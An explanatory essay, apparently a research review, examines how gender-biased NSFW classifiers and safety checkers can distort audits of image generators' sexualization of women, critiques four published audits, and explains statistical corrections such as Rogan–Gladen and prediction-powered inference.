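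But the gender and NSFW classifiers' mistakes may be related, since both can rely on the same feminine features. A woman with short hair and no makeup may be more likely to be misclassified as a man and less likely to be flagged as "sexual". Suppose the NSFW classifier flagged none of the 117 women misclassified as men. The group labelled "women" then keeps every flagged woman but loses 117 unflagged ones. The women's observed rate rises to 24.8%, the men's falls to 4.6%, and the ratio rises to 5.4.

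There is some evidence that gender classifiers' errors vary with how women look. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh and colleagues ran three gender classifiers on cropped faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion. For faces made with the newer version, DeepFace classified 76.5% of the women as women when the prompt gave no attribute, but only 9.7% when the prompt asked for an "unhappy" woman. The unhappy women also tended to look older and less groomed, and to wear no makeup. The study counted a classifier as wrong if it disagreed with the prompt, so some of the errors may come from the generator drawing faces that people would also find ambiguous. The study doesn't report whether the misclassified women were also less likely to get an NSFW flag.

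Research on guessed race suggests that how labels are assigned also matters. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) examines what happens when analysts check decisions for disparities but have to infer people's race from details such as surname and location. Assigning each person to a group once the probability of belonging to it passed a threshold generally overstated the disparity. Dividing each person between the groups according to those probabilities tended to understate it. The direction of each error may differ for pictures, because it depends on how mistakes in the labels relate to the outcome.

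In 12.48% of the pictures that Lyu and colleagues examined, people could not decide on a gender, for instance because there was no face or several people. Standard CLIP assigned a gender to all of these pictures anyway, while tools that first look for a face, such as FairFace, removed over 70% of them. Removing them is better for most purposes, but an audit of sexualization could lose the pictures that show a woman's body without her head. If generators make more such pictures of women than of men, the filter would hide part of the difference the audit was meant to find.

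### Pictures that never reach the count

A generator's safety checker may withhold pictures before a researcher sees them. The researcher can then measure only what users receive, which may be quite different from what the generator made.

Suppose a generator makes 1,000 pictures of women, 200 of them sexual, and 1,000 pictures of men, 100 of them sexual. Its safety checker withholds 80% of the sexual pictures of women, 40% of the sexual pictures of men, and 5% of the harmless pictures of each. That leaves 40 sexual and 760 harmless pictures of women, and 60 sexual and 855 harmless pictures of men. Even a perfect classifier would find that 5.0% of the remaining pictures of women and 6.6% of those of men are sexual, although the generator sexualized women twice as often.

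Commercial generators can also refuse a request before making a picture. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), earlier studies by Balestri of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash found stricter moderation of sexual and female-specific content than of violent or male-specific content. If a system refuses more requests for women, the pictures it does produce may be the tamer ones, and a count based on them would understate the underlying model's tendency to sexualize women.

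Counting the withheld pictures as sexual doesn't solve the problem, because the safety checker's own unequal errors then affect the count. This difficulty arose when *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), the study that introduced the PHASE labels, used 4,614 captions from GCC as prompts for Stable Diffusion. The safety checker flagged 36 of the resulting pictures. Women appeared in 35.04% of the original photographs behind the captions but accounted for 51.61% of the flagged pictures.

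The difference could easily be chance. A share of 51.61% matches 16 out of 31, so the calculation seems to leave out five of the 36 flagged pictures, perhaps because the original photographs had no single gender label. Among the photographs that did have one, 45% showed women, which would predict about 14 out of 31, only two fewer than the actual count. The recorded gender is also that of the person in the original photograph, and the generated picture may show someone else. Even if the difference is real, the results don't show whether Stable Diffusion made more sexual pictures from captions about women or the safety checker was more likely to flag pictures made from those captions, a limitation acknowledged in the study.

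## Which audits of image generators relied on these classifiers, and do their findings hold up?

Published audits of image generators have encountered most of these problems. Four audits published between 2022 and 2026 reported that generators or the tools used with them sexualize women or girls more than men or boys. All four relied on an NSFW classifier for at least part of their evidence. Only two also include evidence that a biased classifier alone could not easily have produced.

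*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested two generators with prompts that gave only an age, from 12 to 18, and a sex. *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (Ghosh and Caliskan, 2023) studied which genders and nationalities Stable Diffusion draws by default, and used an NSFW classifier only after the generator began blocking pictures of women. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, the January 2026 study of attractiveness bias, added NSFW counts to supplement its main tests. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how pictures change when software adjusts them to score higher on a model of human preferences.

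| Audit | Prompts | Generators | Classifier and rule | Main result | Human check of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | A girl or boy of a stated age; 100 pictures per age and sex | VQGAN-CLIP, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Five-category network; "porn", "sexy" or "hentai" counts | Girls up to 73% and 42%; boys never above 9% | 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures, age 18 only |
| Ghosh and Caliskan | Front-facing photo of a person, man, woman or nonbinary person, often with a country; 50 pictures per prompt | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Same network; "sexy" score above "neutral" score | Average "sexy" score 0.26 for "woman", 0.04 for "man" | No figures |
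| *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* | Front photo of a woman or man with a stated race and usually a trait; 200 pictures per combination | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium | Same network; "porn", "sexy" or "hentai" counts | Women flagged more often | None |
| Abdel Magid and colleagues | Full-body photo of a female or male person, usually with a race and an activity | SDXL-Turbo, PixArt-α DMD, SD-Turbo | Freepik's classifier; anything but "neutral" counts | Flagged rate up 19 points for female and 7 for male subjects | None, but a separate measure of bare skin |

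VQGAN-CLIP and the early versions of Stable Diffusion are obsolete, so the first two audits don't describe how current generators behave. They still matter because later studies build on them. Ghosh and Caliskan cite Wolfe and colleagues both for the finding that generators sexualize women and for the classifier's reliability.

### The same scores under different rules

The first three audits used a five-category network by the developer Gant Laborde, but they used its scores differently. Wolfe and colleagues counted a picture if the network put it in any of the three sexual categories. Ghosh and Caliskan compared only two scores and called a picture NSFW if its "sexy" score was higher than its "neutral" score.

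These rules can classify the same picture in opposite ways. A picture that scores 0.90 for "porn", 0.04 for "sexy" and 0.05 for "neutral" is sexual under the first rule but not under the second. A picture that scores 0.60 for "drawing", 0.30 for "sexy" and 0.10 for "neutral" is a harmless drawing under the first rule but NSFW under the second.

Neither rule matches the "porn" threshold that Leu and colleagues tested, so the low error rates they found for this kind of network don't apply here. None of the four audits measured how often the "sexy" category produces false positives on ordinary pictures of women and men, though the findings of the first three depend on that rate.

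### How wrong would the classifier have to be?

Even without that rate, some arithmetic shows how large the error would have to be to explain the biggest gap. Suppose that VQGAN-CLIP sexualized girls no more than boys, that the true rate was 9% for both, and that the classifier caught every sexual picture. The flagged rate for girls would then be 9% plus the false positives among the other 91%. To reach the observed 73%, the false positive rate f would have to satisfy

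0.73 = 0.09 + 0.91 × f,

which gives f = 0.70. The classifier would have to flag about 70% of the non-sexual pictures of girls and none of those of boys. If it missed some sexual pictures, f would have to be higher still. At a detection rate of 60%, for example, it would be 74%.

The highest false positive rate Leu and colleagues found for women was 18.5%, for LAION's classifier. If the network had the same false positive rate for girls, a flagged rate of 73% would still mean a true rate of at least 67%. Random variation can't account for the gap either, since a rate of 73% from 100 pictures has a margin of error of about 9 points.

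The calculation is less reassuring for Stable Diffusion. Its highest rate for girls was 42%, and the same assumptions require a false positive rate of only 36%. That is about twice the worst rate in the tests on photographs, but those tests did not cover the "sexy" category. Some of the 42% may also come from a different classifier, Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which blacked out some of the pictures. Wolfe and colleagues appear to have included these in their results.

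### What the human check shows

Wolfe and colleagues asked whether their classifier was simply more likely to flag women. Two members of the team labelled the 200 VQGAN-CLIP pictures from the age-18 prompts before seeing the classifier's results, using written criteria based on its categories.

| Who judged | Female pictures sexualized | Male pictures sexualized | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
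| First researcher | 75% | 9% | 66 | 8.3 |
| Second researcher | 88% | 12% | 76 | 7.3 |
| Classifier | 47% | 3% | 44 | 15.7 |

The classifier flagged fewer pictures of each sex than either researcher did, which the team found reassuring. But low totals don't show that the flags were correct, because a classifier can miss many sexual pictures and still flag many harmless ones. Checking this requires knowing how many of the 50 flagged pictures the researchers also considered sexualized. The paper doesn't give that number, but it can be calculated from the agreement statistics.

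The statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For two sets of yes/no labels it is

alpha = 4c / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c),

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two sets and c is their covariance. The variances follow from the percentages in the table, so the published alpha fixes the covariance, and with it the overlap. The first researcher labelled 84 of the 200 pictures as sexualized, and the classifier flagged 50. Only an overlap of 49 pictures gives the published alpha of 0.79. The second researcher labelled 100, and only an overlap of all 50 gives the published 0.73. If the team calculated alpha from the yes/no labels, as seems likely, the classifier made one false positive by the first researcher's standard and none by the second's.

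This is much better evidence than the low totals, but the test is still small, because the first researcher considered only 25 of the female pictures not sexualized, and the second only 12. One mistake in 25 is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 20%, but it rules out a rate of 70%.

The classifier's misses are less reassuring, because it may have missed a larger share of the sexualized pictures of men than of women. By the first researcher's labels, it caught about 62% of the sexualized female pictures and at most 3 of the 9 sexualized male ones. By the second researcher's labels, it caught 53% and 25%. The male numbers are too small to establish a difference, but one of this size would explain why the gap between women and men was smaller in percentage points by the classifier's count than by the researchers', while the ratio of women to men was about twice as high.

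The finding holds up well for adults drawn by VQGAN-CLIP. The researchers could have a double standard of their own, since raters can see the sex of the person in a picture. Their criteria also counted framing that leaves out the face, which is closer to objectification than to sexual content. But only a very strong double standard would produce a gap of 66 points.

The 73% figure is less secure. It comes from a prompt for an age under 18, and for ethical reasons the team did not look at those pictures. At age 18 the classifier's rate was 47%, a drop of 26 points, which is too large to be chance. Wolfe and colleagues could not say for certain why it fell. They noted that their own figures for age 18 were consistent with the classifier's 73%, but this compares people's judgments at one age with the classifier's at another.

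If the classifier had caught only 53% or 62% of the sexualized pictures at the younger age too, and had hardly ever flagged any others, it could not have flagged 73% of the pictures even if all of them had been sexualized. So it probably behaved differently on those pictures, either missing fewer sexualized ones or wrongly flagging more of the others. With 100 pictures, chance could explain the discrepancy under the first researcher's labels, but hardly under the second's. The generator almost certainly did sexualize girls more than boys, given how large an error would be needed to explain away the gap between them. But the classifier's accuracy on the pictures behind the 73% figure is unknown, and nobody can properly check it by looking at them.

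The team checked no pictures from Stable Diffusion. The 42% figure appeared at age 18 as well as at a younger age, so the same two researchers could have labelled the adult pictures. A real gap in Stable Diffusion's pictures seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

### Does a classifier that misses sexual images understate the gap?

Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that the stereotypes they report might come from the classifier and not from Stable Diffusion. They argue that this does not undermine their study, because Wolfe and colleagues had found that the classifier produces more false negatives than human annotators and so labels too few images as NSFW.

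That would answer the claim that the classifier exaggerates the total amount of sexual content, but a comparison between women and men depends on whether the errors differ between the two groups. Suppose 10% of the pictures of each sex are sexual, and the classifier catches 60% of those of women and 30% of those of men, roughly as in the human check. Suppose also that it never flags a harmless picture. It then reports 6% for women and 3% for men. Every flag is correct and both figures are too low, but women appear to be sexualized twice as often as men.

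Missing many sexual pictures also doesn't stop a classifier from raising false alarms. *DiffusionDB* (2022), a paper on a large collection of prompts and pictures from users of Stable Diffusion, gives a real example. Its makers used another network with five similar categories, and flagged a picture if its three sexual scores added up to more than 0.5. They then labelled a sample by hand. Only 31.5% of the flagged pictures were NSFW, and the classifier caught only about 30% of the NSFW pictures. (Before the makers adjusted for their sampling, the detection rate had looked like 97%, because flagged pictures made up half of the sample.)

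A classifier with those two figures could report a gender gap that doesn't exist. Suppose there are 10,000 pictures of women and 10,000 of men, with 200 sexual pictures in each group, and the classifier catches 60 in each. If only 31.5% of its flags are correct, it flags 381 pictures in total, 261 of them wrongly. If 200 of the wrong flags fall on women and 61 on men, the classifier reports 260 sexual pictures of women and 121 of men. Its total is below the true count of 400, but it shows a twofold gender gap where there is none. The example therefore satisfies the condition that Ghosh and Caliskan rely on, yet the conclusion about gender is false. The split of wrong flags between women and men is an assumption, because *DiffusionDB* does not break its errors down by gender.

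Ghosh and Caliskan would have done better to point out that Wolfe and colleagues found almost no false positives in their check. Even this would be weak support, because that check used VQGAN-CLIP images, which were often cartoonish or distorted, while Ghosh and Caliskan asked a newer generator for front-facing photos. Qu and colleagues found that accuracy differs greatly between kinds of pictures, so the check on VQGAN-CLIP images does not cover the newer generator's images.

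The gap between the average scores, 0.26 for "woman" and 0.04 for "man", is therefore hard to interpret. The study doesn't report what harmless portraits of each sex would score. If harmless portraits of women averaged 0.26 on this network, the generated pictures of women scored no higher than harmless ones. That may be unlikely, but the study can't rule it out. By the study's own rule, the average picture of a woman was not NSFW, since its "neutral" score was 0.72. Stable Diffusion 2.1 may well have sexualized women more than men, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

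### Comparisons among women

Ghosh and Caliskan's comparison of countries is more reliable, because every picture in it comes from a prompt for a woman. A classifier that simply scored women higher than men would raise the numbers for every country.

| Prompt | Average "sexy" score | Average "neutral" score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman from Venezuela | 0.77 | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Woman from Colombia | 0.73 | 0.51 | 1.24 |
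| Woman from Mexico | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.20 |
| Woman from India | 0.39 | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Woman from the USA | 0.32 | 0.69 | 1.01 |
| Woman from the UK | 0.16 | 0.89 | 1.05 |
| Woman from Japan | 0.13 | 0.90 | 1.03 |

The classifier must have reacted to something that differed between the Venezuelan and the Japanese pictures. Ghosh and Caliskan examined the pictures and report that those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women showed and accentuated the breasts and hips. They don't say how many pictures did this. DW's search-engine investigation found a similar pattern with Google's classifier, which tagged far more pictures of Brazilian and Dominican women than of American women as racy. That two classifiers showed similar patterns, one on generated pictures and the other on search results, makes it more likely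 that the difference is in the pictures.

The exact numbers are unreliable. The network's scores for its five categories add up to 1, so the averages for "sexy" and "neutral" together should not exceed 1. They do in every row of this table, by as much as 0.24 for Colombia, so at least some of the averages must be wrong. The score for the UK is 0.16 in the paper's table and 0.11 in its text. A difference as large as the one between 0.77 and 0.13 could remain after errors of this size were corrected, but the smaller differences, such as the one between the USA and India, might not.

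Stable Diffusion withheld 17 of the 150 pictures (11%) for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru, which adds a little more doubt. Ghosh and Caliskan say that the average scores would otherwise have been higher, but this assumes that the safety checker was right. It had wrongly flagged 5.5% of women in the GCC photographs, so several of the 17 pictures may have been harmless. The effect on the averages is small either way. The three prompts averaged 0.71. If that covers only the 133 remaining pictures, adding 17 with the maximum score of 1 would raise it to 0.74, and adding 17 with a score of 0.2 would lower it to 0.65.

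The paper has further evidence that the scores partly track content. In what they call a quick and informal analysis, Ghosh and Caliskan ran the high-scoring prompts through Safe Latent Diffusion, a version of the generator that suppresses inappropriate content. Prompts that had averaged between 0.6 and 0.8 now scored between 0.4 and 0.5. The prompts described the same people, so the drop probably reflects less revealing pictures. It is unknown how much of the remaining 0.4 to 0.5 is due to content and how much to the classifier's gender bias.

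Even when a comparison includes only women, differences in apparent age could skew it. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compared how often images were flagged across traits such as "happy" and "unhappy", and found that women drawn with positive traits tended to look younger. Leu and colleagues found that LAION's classifier produced more false positives on younger people. If Laborde's network has the same weakness, it could flag "happy" women more often than "unhappy" women in identical clothes. Age could also skew the comparison between the two versions of Stable Diffusion, because the newer version draws younger faces.

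### A caveat that changes nothing

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm* concedes more than Ghosh and Caliskan do. It acknowledges that NSFW detectors may tend to flag more pictures of women, but says its analysis "nonetheless offers insight" into how generators depict gendered exposure.

The results do not take this concession into account. The study does not correct for the bias, use hand-labeled pictures to measure it, or give a range for how large the gap might be if the detector were biased. Its charts show the flagged rates, but its text reports only that the detector flagged women more often than men.

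The team ran the detector to check its impression that women in the uncropped pictures had bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often than men, whatever trait the prompt named. If that impression is correct, even a fair detector will probably flag more women, but a biased detector will flag more women even if the impression is wrong. Once the team admits that its detector may be biased, the higher rate for women does little to confirm the impression.

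The impression may still be right, because the generators produced 13,200 pictures each, the prompts for women and men were otherwise identical, and the people who looked at the pictures noticed the same pattern in both versions. Counting bare shoulders and low necklines in a few hundred pictures of each sex would have tested it without an NSFW detector. The NSFW part of the study adds almost nothing to the visual impression, and neither shows how large any gap is.

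### What CLIP associates with women

Wolfe and colleagues also tested CLIP itself for sexual associations, without using an NSFW classifier. For each of three fields (science, medicine and business), they collected 20 photographs of women and 20 of men from Google Images, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. Then they measured how close each photograph was in CLIP's embedding space to sexual descriptions such as "person to kiss" and to professional ones such as "scientist".

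The association score s of a photograph is its average similarity to the sexual descriptions minus its average similarity to the professional ones. The effect size is

d = (average s for women − average s for men) / standard deviation of s over all the photographs.

The team tested nine CLIP models and found a statistically significant effect in eight of them for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect had a d of 1.20, where 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

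These results are often easy to misread because s is a difference. A woman's photograph can get a higher s by being closer to the sexual descriptions or further from the professional ones. Suppose that photographs of female and male executives both have a similarity of 0.15 to the sexual descriptions, but the women's photographs have a similarity of 0.20 to "CEO" and the men's 0.25. Then s is −0.05 for the women and −0.10 for the men. The test would show a link between women and sex, although the only difference is that CLIP rates the men's photographs as more similar to "CEO", which is a different bias. Replacing the professional descriptions with neutral ones such as "person" would show how much of the effect comes from the sexual descriptions.

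Even if all of it is, the result doesn't show where a gap in an audit comes from. Stable Diffusion 1.4 encodes its prompts with a CLIP ViT-L/14 model, and LAION's classifier and the safety checker process images with the same design. In the test, this model had effect sizes of 1.11 for medicine and 0.68 for business, and almost none for science. Such an association could lead a generator to draw women more sexually, and could equally lead a classifier to score ordinary pictures of women as more sexual. An auditor who uses a CLIP-based classifier on a CLIP-based generator may be measuring the same association twice. Laborde's network is not built on CLIP, which is a point in favor of the first three audits.

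In another experiment, the team used a psychology database to compare photographs of the same ten women in a black shirt and in a black bra, showing anger, sadness, happiness or no emotion. Seven of the nine models linked strongly expressed anger more closely to the photographs with the shirt, and five did so for sadness. A captioning program built on CLIP used words for the women's emotions less than half as often when they wore the bra. The team interprets this as objectification, because the models seem to associate women less with their emotions when they are partly clothed.

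The ViT-L/14 model showed no significant effect for anger or sadness, and the effect reversed for strongly expressed happiness (d = −1.08). The database also contains no men, and Wolfe and colleagues know of no equivalent that does. So, like the Guardian's test with a bra, the experiment shows that a garment matters but can't show whether the person's sex does.

### Measuring bare skin as well

Abdel Magid and colleagues ran a stronger test of a narrower question. They studied reward models, which score pictures on qualities such as how much people would like them. Developers use these models to train generators and to pick the best of several outputs. The team used them to adjust pictures directly, with a method called ReNO. A generator starts from random noise, and ReNO changes that noise in 100 small steps to raise the finished picture's reward.

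Every prompt asked for a full-body photo of a "female" or "male" person. Most also specified one of six races and one of 35 activities or objects, such as eating a pizza or standing next to a fire hydrant. Every prompt for a woman had an exact counterpart for a man. The team classified each picture before and after the adjustment, using a model from the company Freepik. The model sorts pictures into "neutral", "low", "medium" and "high", and the team counted anything other than "neutral" as NSFW.

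PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between generated pictures, had the strongest effect. It raised the NSFW rate by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. These figures average the change for each picture, which is 1 if it became NSFW, −1 if it stopped being NSFW and 0 otherwise. The largest rise for any combination of generator and reward model was 25 points.

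This audit compares images before and after the adjustment, so unlike the other three, it largely cancels out a constant tendency to flag harmless pictures of women. It doesn't correct for a lower detection rate for men. Suppose Freepik's classifier detected 62% of sexual pictures of women and 33% of those of men, as Laborde's network may have done in the human check, and made no false positives. The true increases would then be about 31 points for women and 21 for men, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2.7. The false positive rate for women might also rise during the adjustment, and the comparison would not cancel out that rise.

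Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that NSFW models may flag certain bodies disproportionately, and they give no error rates by gender for Freepik's. Unlike *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, however, they added a measure that makes no judgment about what is sexual. Software divides the person in each picture into body skin, face, clothes and hair, and the skin exposure is

body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair),

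with each part measured by its area in the picture. If a person's body skin takes up 15 of 100 units, the exposure is 15%. If the adjustment replaces trousers with shorts and uncovers 15 more units, it rises to 30%. Bare skin on a man's chest counts exactly as much as bare skin on a woman's, so the gendered rules in the vendors' definitions play no part.

With PickScore, skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. A biased NSFW classifier can't explain that difference. The segmentation software used to measure exposure could make errors, such as mistaking beige clothing for skin, but to explain the difference, these errors would have to become more common during the adjustment and affect women more. Long hair, if anything, lowers women's measured exposure, because it adds to the total area and can cover skin.

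The team also adjusted pictures for a mechanical score based on fine detail in the image, which contains no human preferences. This helps rule out the possibility that adjustment of any kind would confuse the classifier. PickScore raised both measures more than any other score tested. Two of the other reward models, ImageReward and LAION's aesthetic predictor, showed similar gaps between women and men in the NSFW rate with one of the generators.

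The team notes that skin exposure is not the same as sexualization. Some of the prompts put the person on a beach or next to a surfboard, where a change into swimwear is unremarkable. The two measures are also not fully independent, since more bare skin probably makes an NSFW flag more likely. The published examples show undressing, sexualized poses and nudity, but the team selected them. The evidence is good that optimizing for PickScore increases skin exposure more for women than for men, but the factor of 2.7 for NSFW content is much less certain. The result also does not show how often the three generators sexualize women in unadjusted pictures.

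## How can an audit separate the generator's bias from the classifier's?

Abdel Magid and colleagues avoided part of the problem by also measuring bare skin. A more general solution is to have people label a sample of the pictures, work out how often the classifier is wrong about women and about men, and correct the counts. Two hundred labels for each sex can be enough to show that a fourfold gap is false.

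### Labelling a sample

The auditor starts by writing down what counts as sexual, including how the definition treats swimwear, breastfeeding, art, and men's and women's bare chests. She also chooses the classifier's threshold before she sees any results, and records the versions of the generator and the classifier.

Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples makes 10,000 pictures of each sex, since running a classifier takes little compute. As before, 5% of each group are sexual, and LAION's classifier catches 90% of those and has the same false positive rates as on the GCC photographs. It flags 2,210 pictures of women and 513 of men. For each sex, she picks 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pictures at random. Two people label all 400 in mixed order, without seeing the scores, the prompts or each other's answers. A third person labels any picture they disagree on, as in the study by Qu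 and colleagues.

| | Pictures | Labelled | Labelled sexual | Pictures each label stands for | Estimated sexual pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, flagged | 2,210 | 100 | 20 | 22.1 | 442 |
| Women, not flagged | 7,790 | 100 | 1 | 77.9 | 78 |
| Men, flagged | 513 | 100 | 88 | 5.1 | 451 |
| Men, not flagged | 9,487 | 100 | 1 | 94.9 | 95 |

Her estimates are 5.2% for women and 5.5% for men, compared with 22.1% and 5.1% from the classifier alone. The difference between her estimates has a margin of error of roughly 3 points, so she can rule out the 17-point gap in the raw counts. A smaller gap is still possible, since the rate for women could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.7 times the rate for men.

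She can estimate the error rates from the same labels, but only if she weights them. The classifier flagged 80 of the 179 harmless pictures of women in her sample, or 45%, which far overstates the false positive rate because she deliberately included so many flagged pictures. With the weights from the table, the rate is about 19%. *DiffusionDB* needed the same kind of adjustment.

The detection rate remains uncertain even with the weights. The estimate for women is 85%, but it would be 100% if the raters had found no sexual pictures among the unflagged ones, and 74% if they had found two. The estimated true rate would change much less, to 4.4% or 6.0% respectively. An auditor with a small sample should therefore trust her estimate of the true rate more than her estimate of the detection rate.

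### Correcting a count with borrowed error rates

Someone who wants to reinterpret a published audit often has no access to the pictures. She can still correct the count if she knows the classifier's error rates from another test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening. It is the formula for the observed rate, solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

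For the women in the example, this gives (22.1 − 18.53) / (90 − 18.53) = 3.57 / 71.47, or 5.0%. For the men, it gives (5.13 − 0.66) / (90 − 0.66), which is also 5.0%.

The correction works perfectly here because the example uses the right error rates, but even a small mistake in the false positive rate would change the answer considerably.

| Assumed false positive rate for women | Corrected rate for women |
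|---|---|
| 5.1% (the COCO rate) | 20.0% |
| 16.5% | 7.6% |
| 18.53% (the GCC rate) | 5.0% |
| 20.5% | 2.3% |
| 23% | −1.3% |

When the assumed false positive rate is near the correct value, each point of error in it moves the estimate by about 1.3 points in the opposite direction. A one-point error in the detection rate moves the estimate by less than 0.1 points. This small effect is helpful because detection rates are hard to find, but it holds only when sexual pictures are rare.

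If the researcher used the COCO rates for both sexes, she would get 20.0% for women and 4.9% for men. The fourfold gap would remain, and the correction would make the gap look more trustworthy.

The last row gives a negative share of pictures, which is impossible. This can happen by chance or because the borrowed rate is too high for these pictures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to an AI system that judged whether pairs of review comments were similar, and set negative results to zero. An auditor who does this should also publish the original number, because a result far below zero suggests that the borrowed rates don't fit.

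Borrowed rates also have their own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes it. If q is the observed rate among n pictures, p the corrected rate, and f and d the false positive and detection rates, estimated from m₀ harmless and m₁ sexual pictures, then

variance of p ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² d(1 − d)/m₁] / (d − f)².

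The margin of error is about twice the square root of this. With 10,000 pictures of women and error rates estimated from 100 harmless and 100 sexual pictures, the corrected rate is 5% with a margin of about 10 percentage points. Nearly all of that margin comes from the middle term, the uncertainty about false positives. Labelling more harmless pictures would therefore reduce the margin, but scoring more pictures would hardly change it. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample, such as 10 of each type, and using it to decide how to divide the rest.

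### Combining human and machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* is a newer method that combines a few human labels with many machine labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed that it gives valid margins of error without any assumptions about the model that supplies the machine labels. In its simplest form,

estimate = machine average over all pictures + average of (human label − machine label) over the labelled sample.

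Suppose the researcher picks 200 pictures of women at random. The classifier flagged 44 of them, but the raters call 10 sexual, so the classifier overcounted by 34 in 200, or 17 percentage points. She subtracts this from the 22.1% that the classifier flagged in the larger set and gets 5.1%, without calculating a detection rate or a false positive rate. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) sets out the conditions for this method. The sample and the larger set must both be random draws from the same population, and the classifier must be independent of the pictures used for the estimate, so one trained on the labelled sample would not qualify.

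A valid estimate can still be imprecise. If a classifier makes many mistakes, including its labels may add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing how much weight the machine labels get, a number λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (machine average over all pictures − machine average over the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the simple form above. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the machine labels are biased, and with a suitable λ it is never less precise than an estimate from human labels alone.

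For the error rates in the example, the table gives approximate margins of error, in percentage points, with 200 human labels per sex, assuming the classifier has scored a very large number of pictures.

| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random pictures, human labels only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Same labels used for the Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Same labels, prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
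| Same labels, prediction-powered, best λ | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 100 flagged and 100 unflagged, weighted | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The classifier makes few mistakes on pictures of men, so using its scores cuts the margin of error to about half of what the human labels give alone. On pictures of women, it raises so many false alarms that the best λ is only about 0.2, and the researcher would do almost as well using her 200 labels alone. For these pictures, the classifier is mainly useful for choosing which ones to label.

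Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. Their condition requires an accuracy of about 96% if a classifier is equally accurate on sexual and harmless pictures and 5% of the pictures are sexual. They tested the correction on AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone, though the correction removed most of the bias. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes for calibration, their intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate at least 95% of the time but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

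*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also derives the Rogan–Gladen correction for AI judges, and finds that PPI++ is more precise. But Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference fails if the true rate differs between the labelled pictures and the ones under study. Suppose the researcher reuses labels from an older generator that made 40% of its pictures of women sexual. The classifier flagged 47.1% of that generator's pictures of women, so it overcounted by 7.1 points. Subtracting 7.1 points from the new generator's 22.1% gives 15%, when the true rate is 5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 5%, as long as the classifier's error rates had stayed the same. It is therefore the better choice when the labels come from an older generator, while PPI++ is better when they come from the generator under study.

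### Why women and men need separate error rates

Using one pair of error rates for both sexes, estimated from a mixed sample, may save money, but it widens the observed gap between women and men. In the running example, the average false positive rate is 9.6%. Using it for everyone gives estimates of 15.6% for women and −5.6% for men, so the false gap grows from 17 points to 21. Shared rates always have this effect because the formula divides the observed gap by d − f, which is less than 1.

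Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem when one language model judged two others. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. PPI++ with separate labels for each model put Gemma 14.9 points ahead, but its interval also missed the true value. Fiedler did not study gender, but the algebra is the same if women and men replace the two models.

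Fiedler recommends reporting d − f (known in statistics as Youden's J) for each group and treating a large difference between the groups as a warning. But equal values of J don't guarantee that it is safe to use the same rates for both groups. A classifier with a detection rate (d) of 95% and a false positive rate (f) of 15% for women, and 85% and 5% for men, has a J of 0.80 for both. If 5% of each group's pictures were sexual, it would flag 19% of the women's and 9% of the men's. An audit should therefore publish both rates for each sex.

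### From photographs to generated pictures

Most published error rates come from photographs, and the Rogan–Gladen correction needs them to hold for generated pictures too. Qu and colleagues tested this for sexual content by comparing images from the web with AI-generated ones. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

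F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

| Classifier | F1, real-world images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| NSFW_Detector, built on CLIP | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded, trained on AI-generated images | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA, an open vision-language model | 0.674 | 0.866 |

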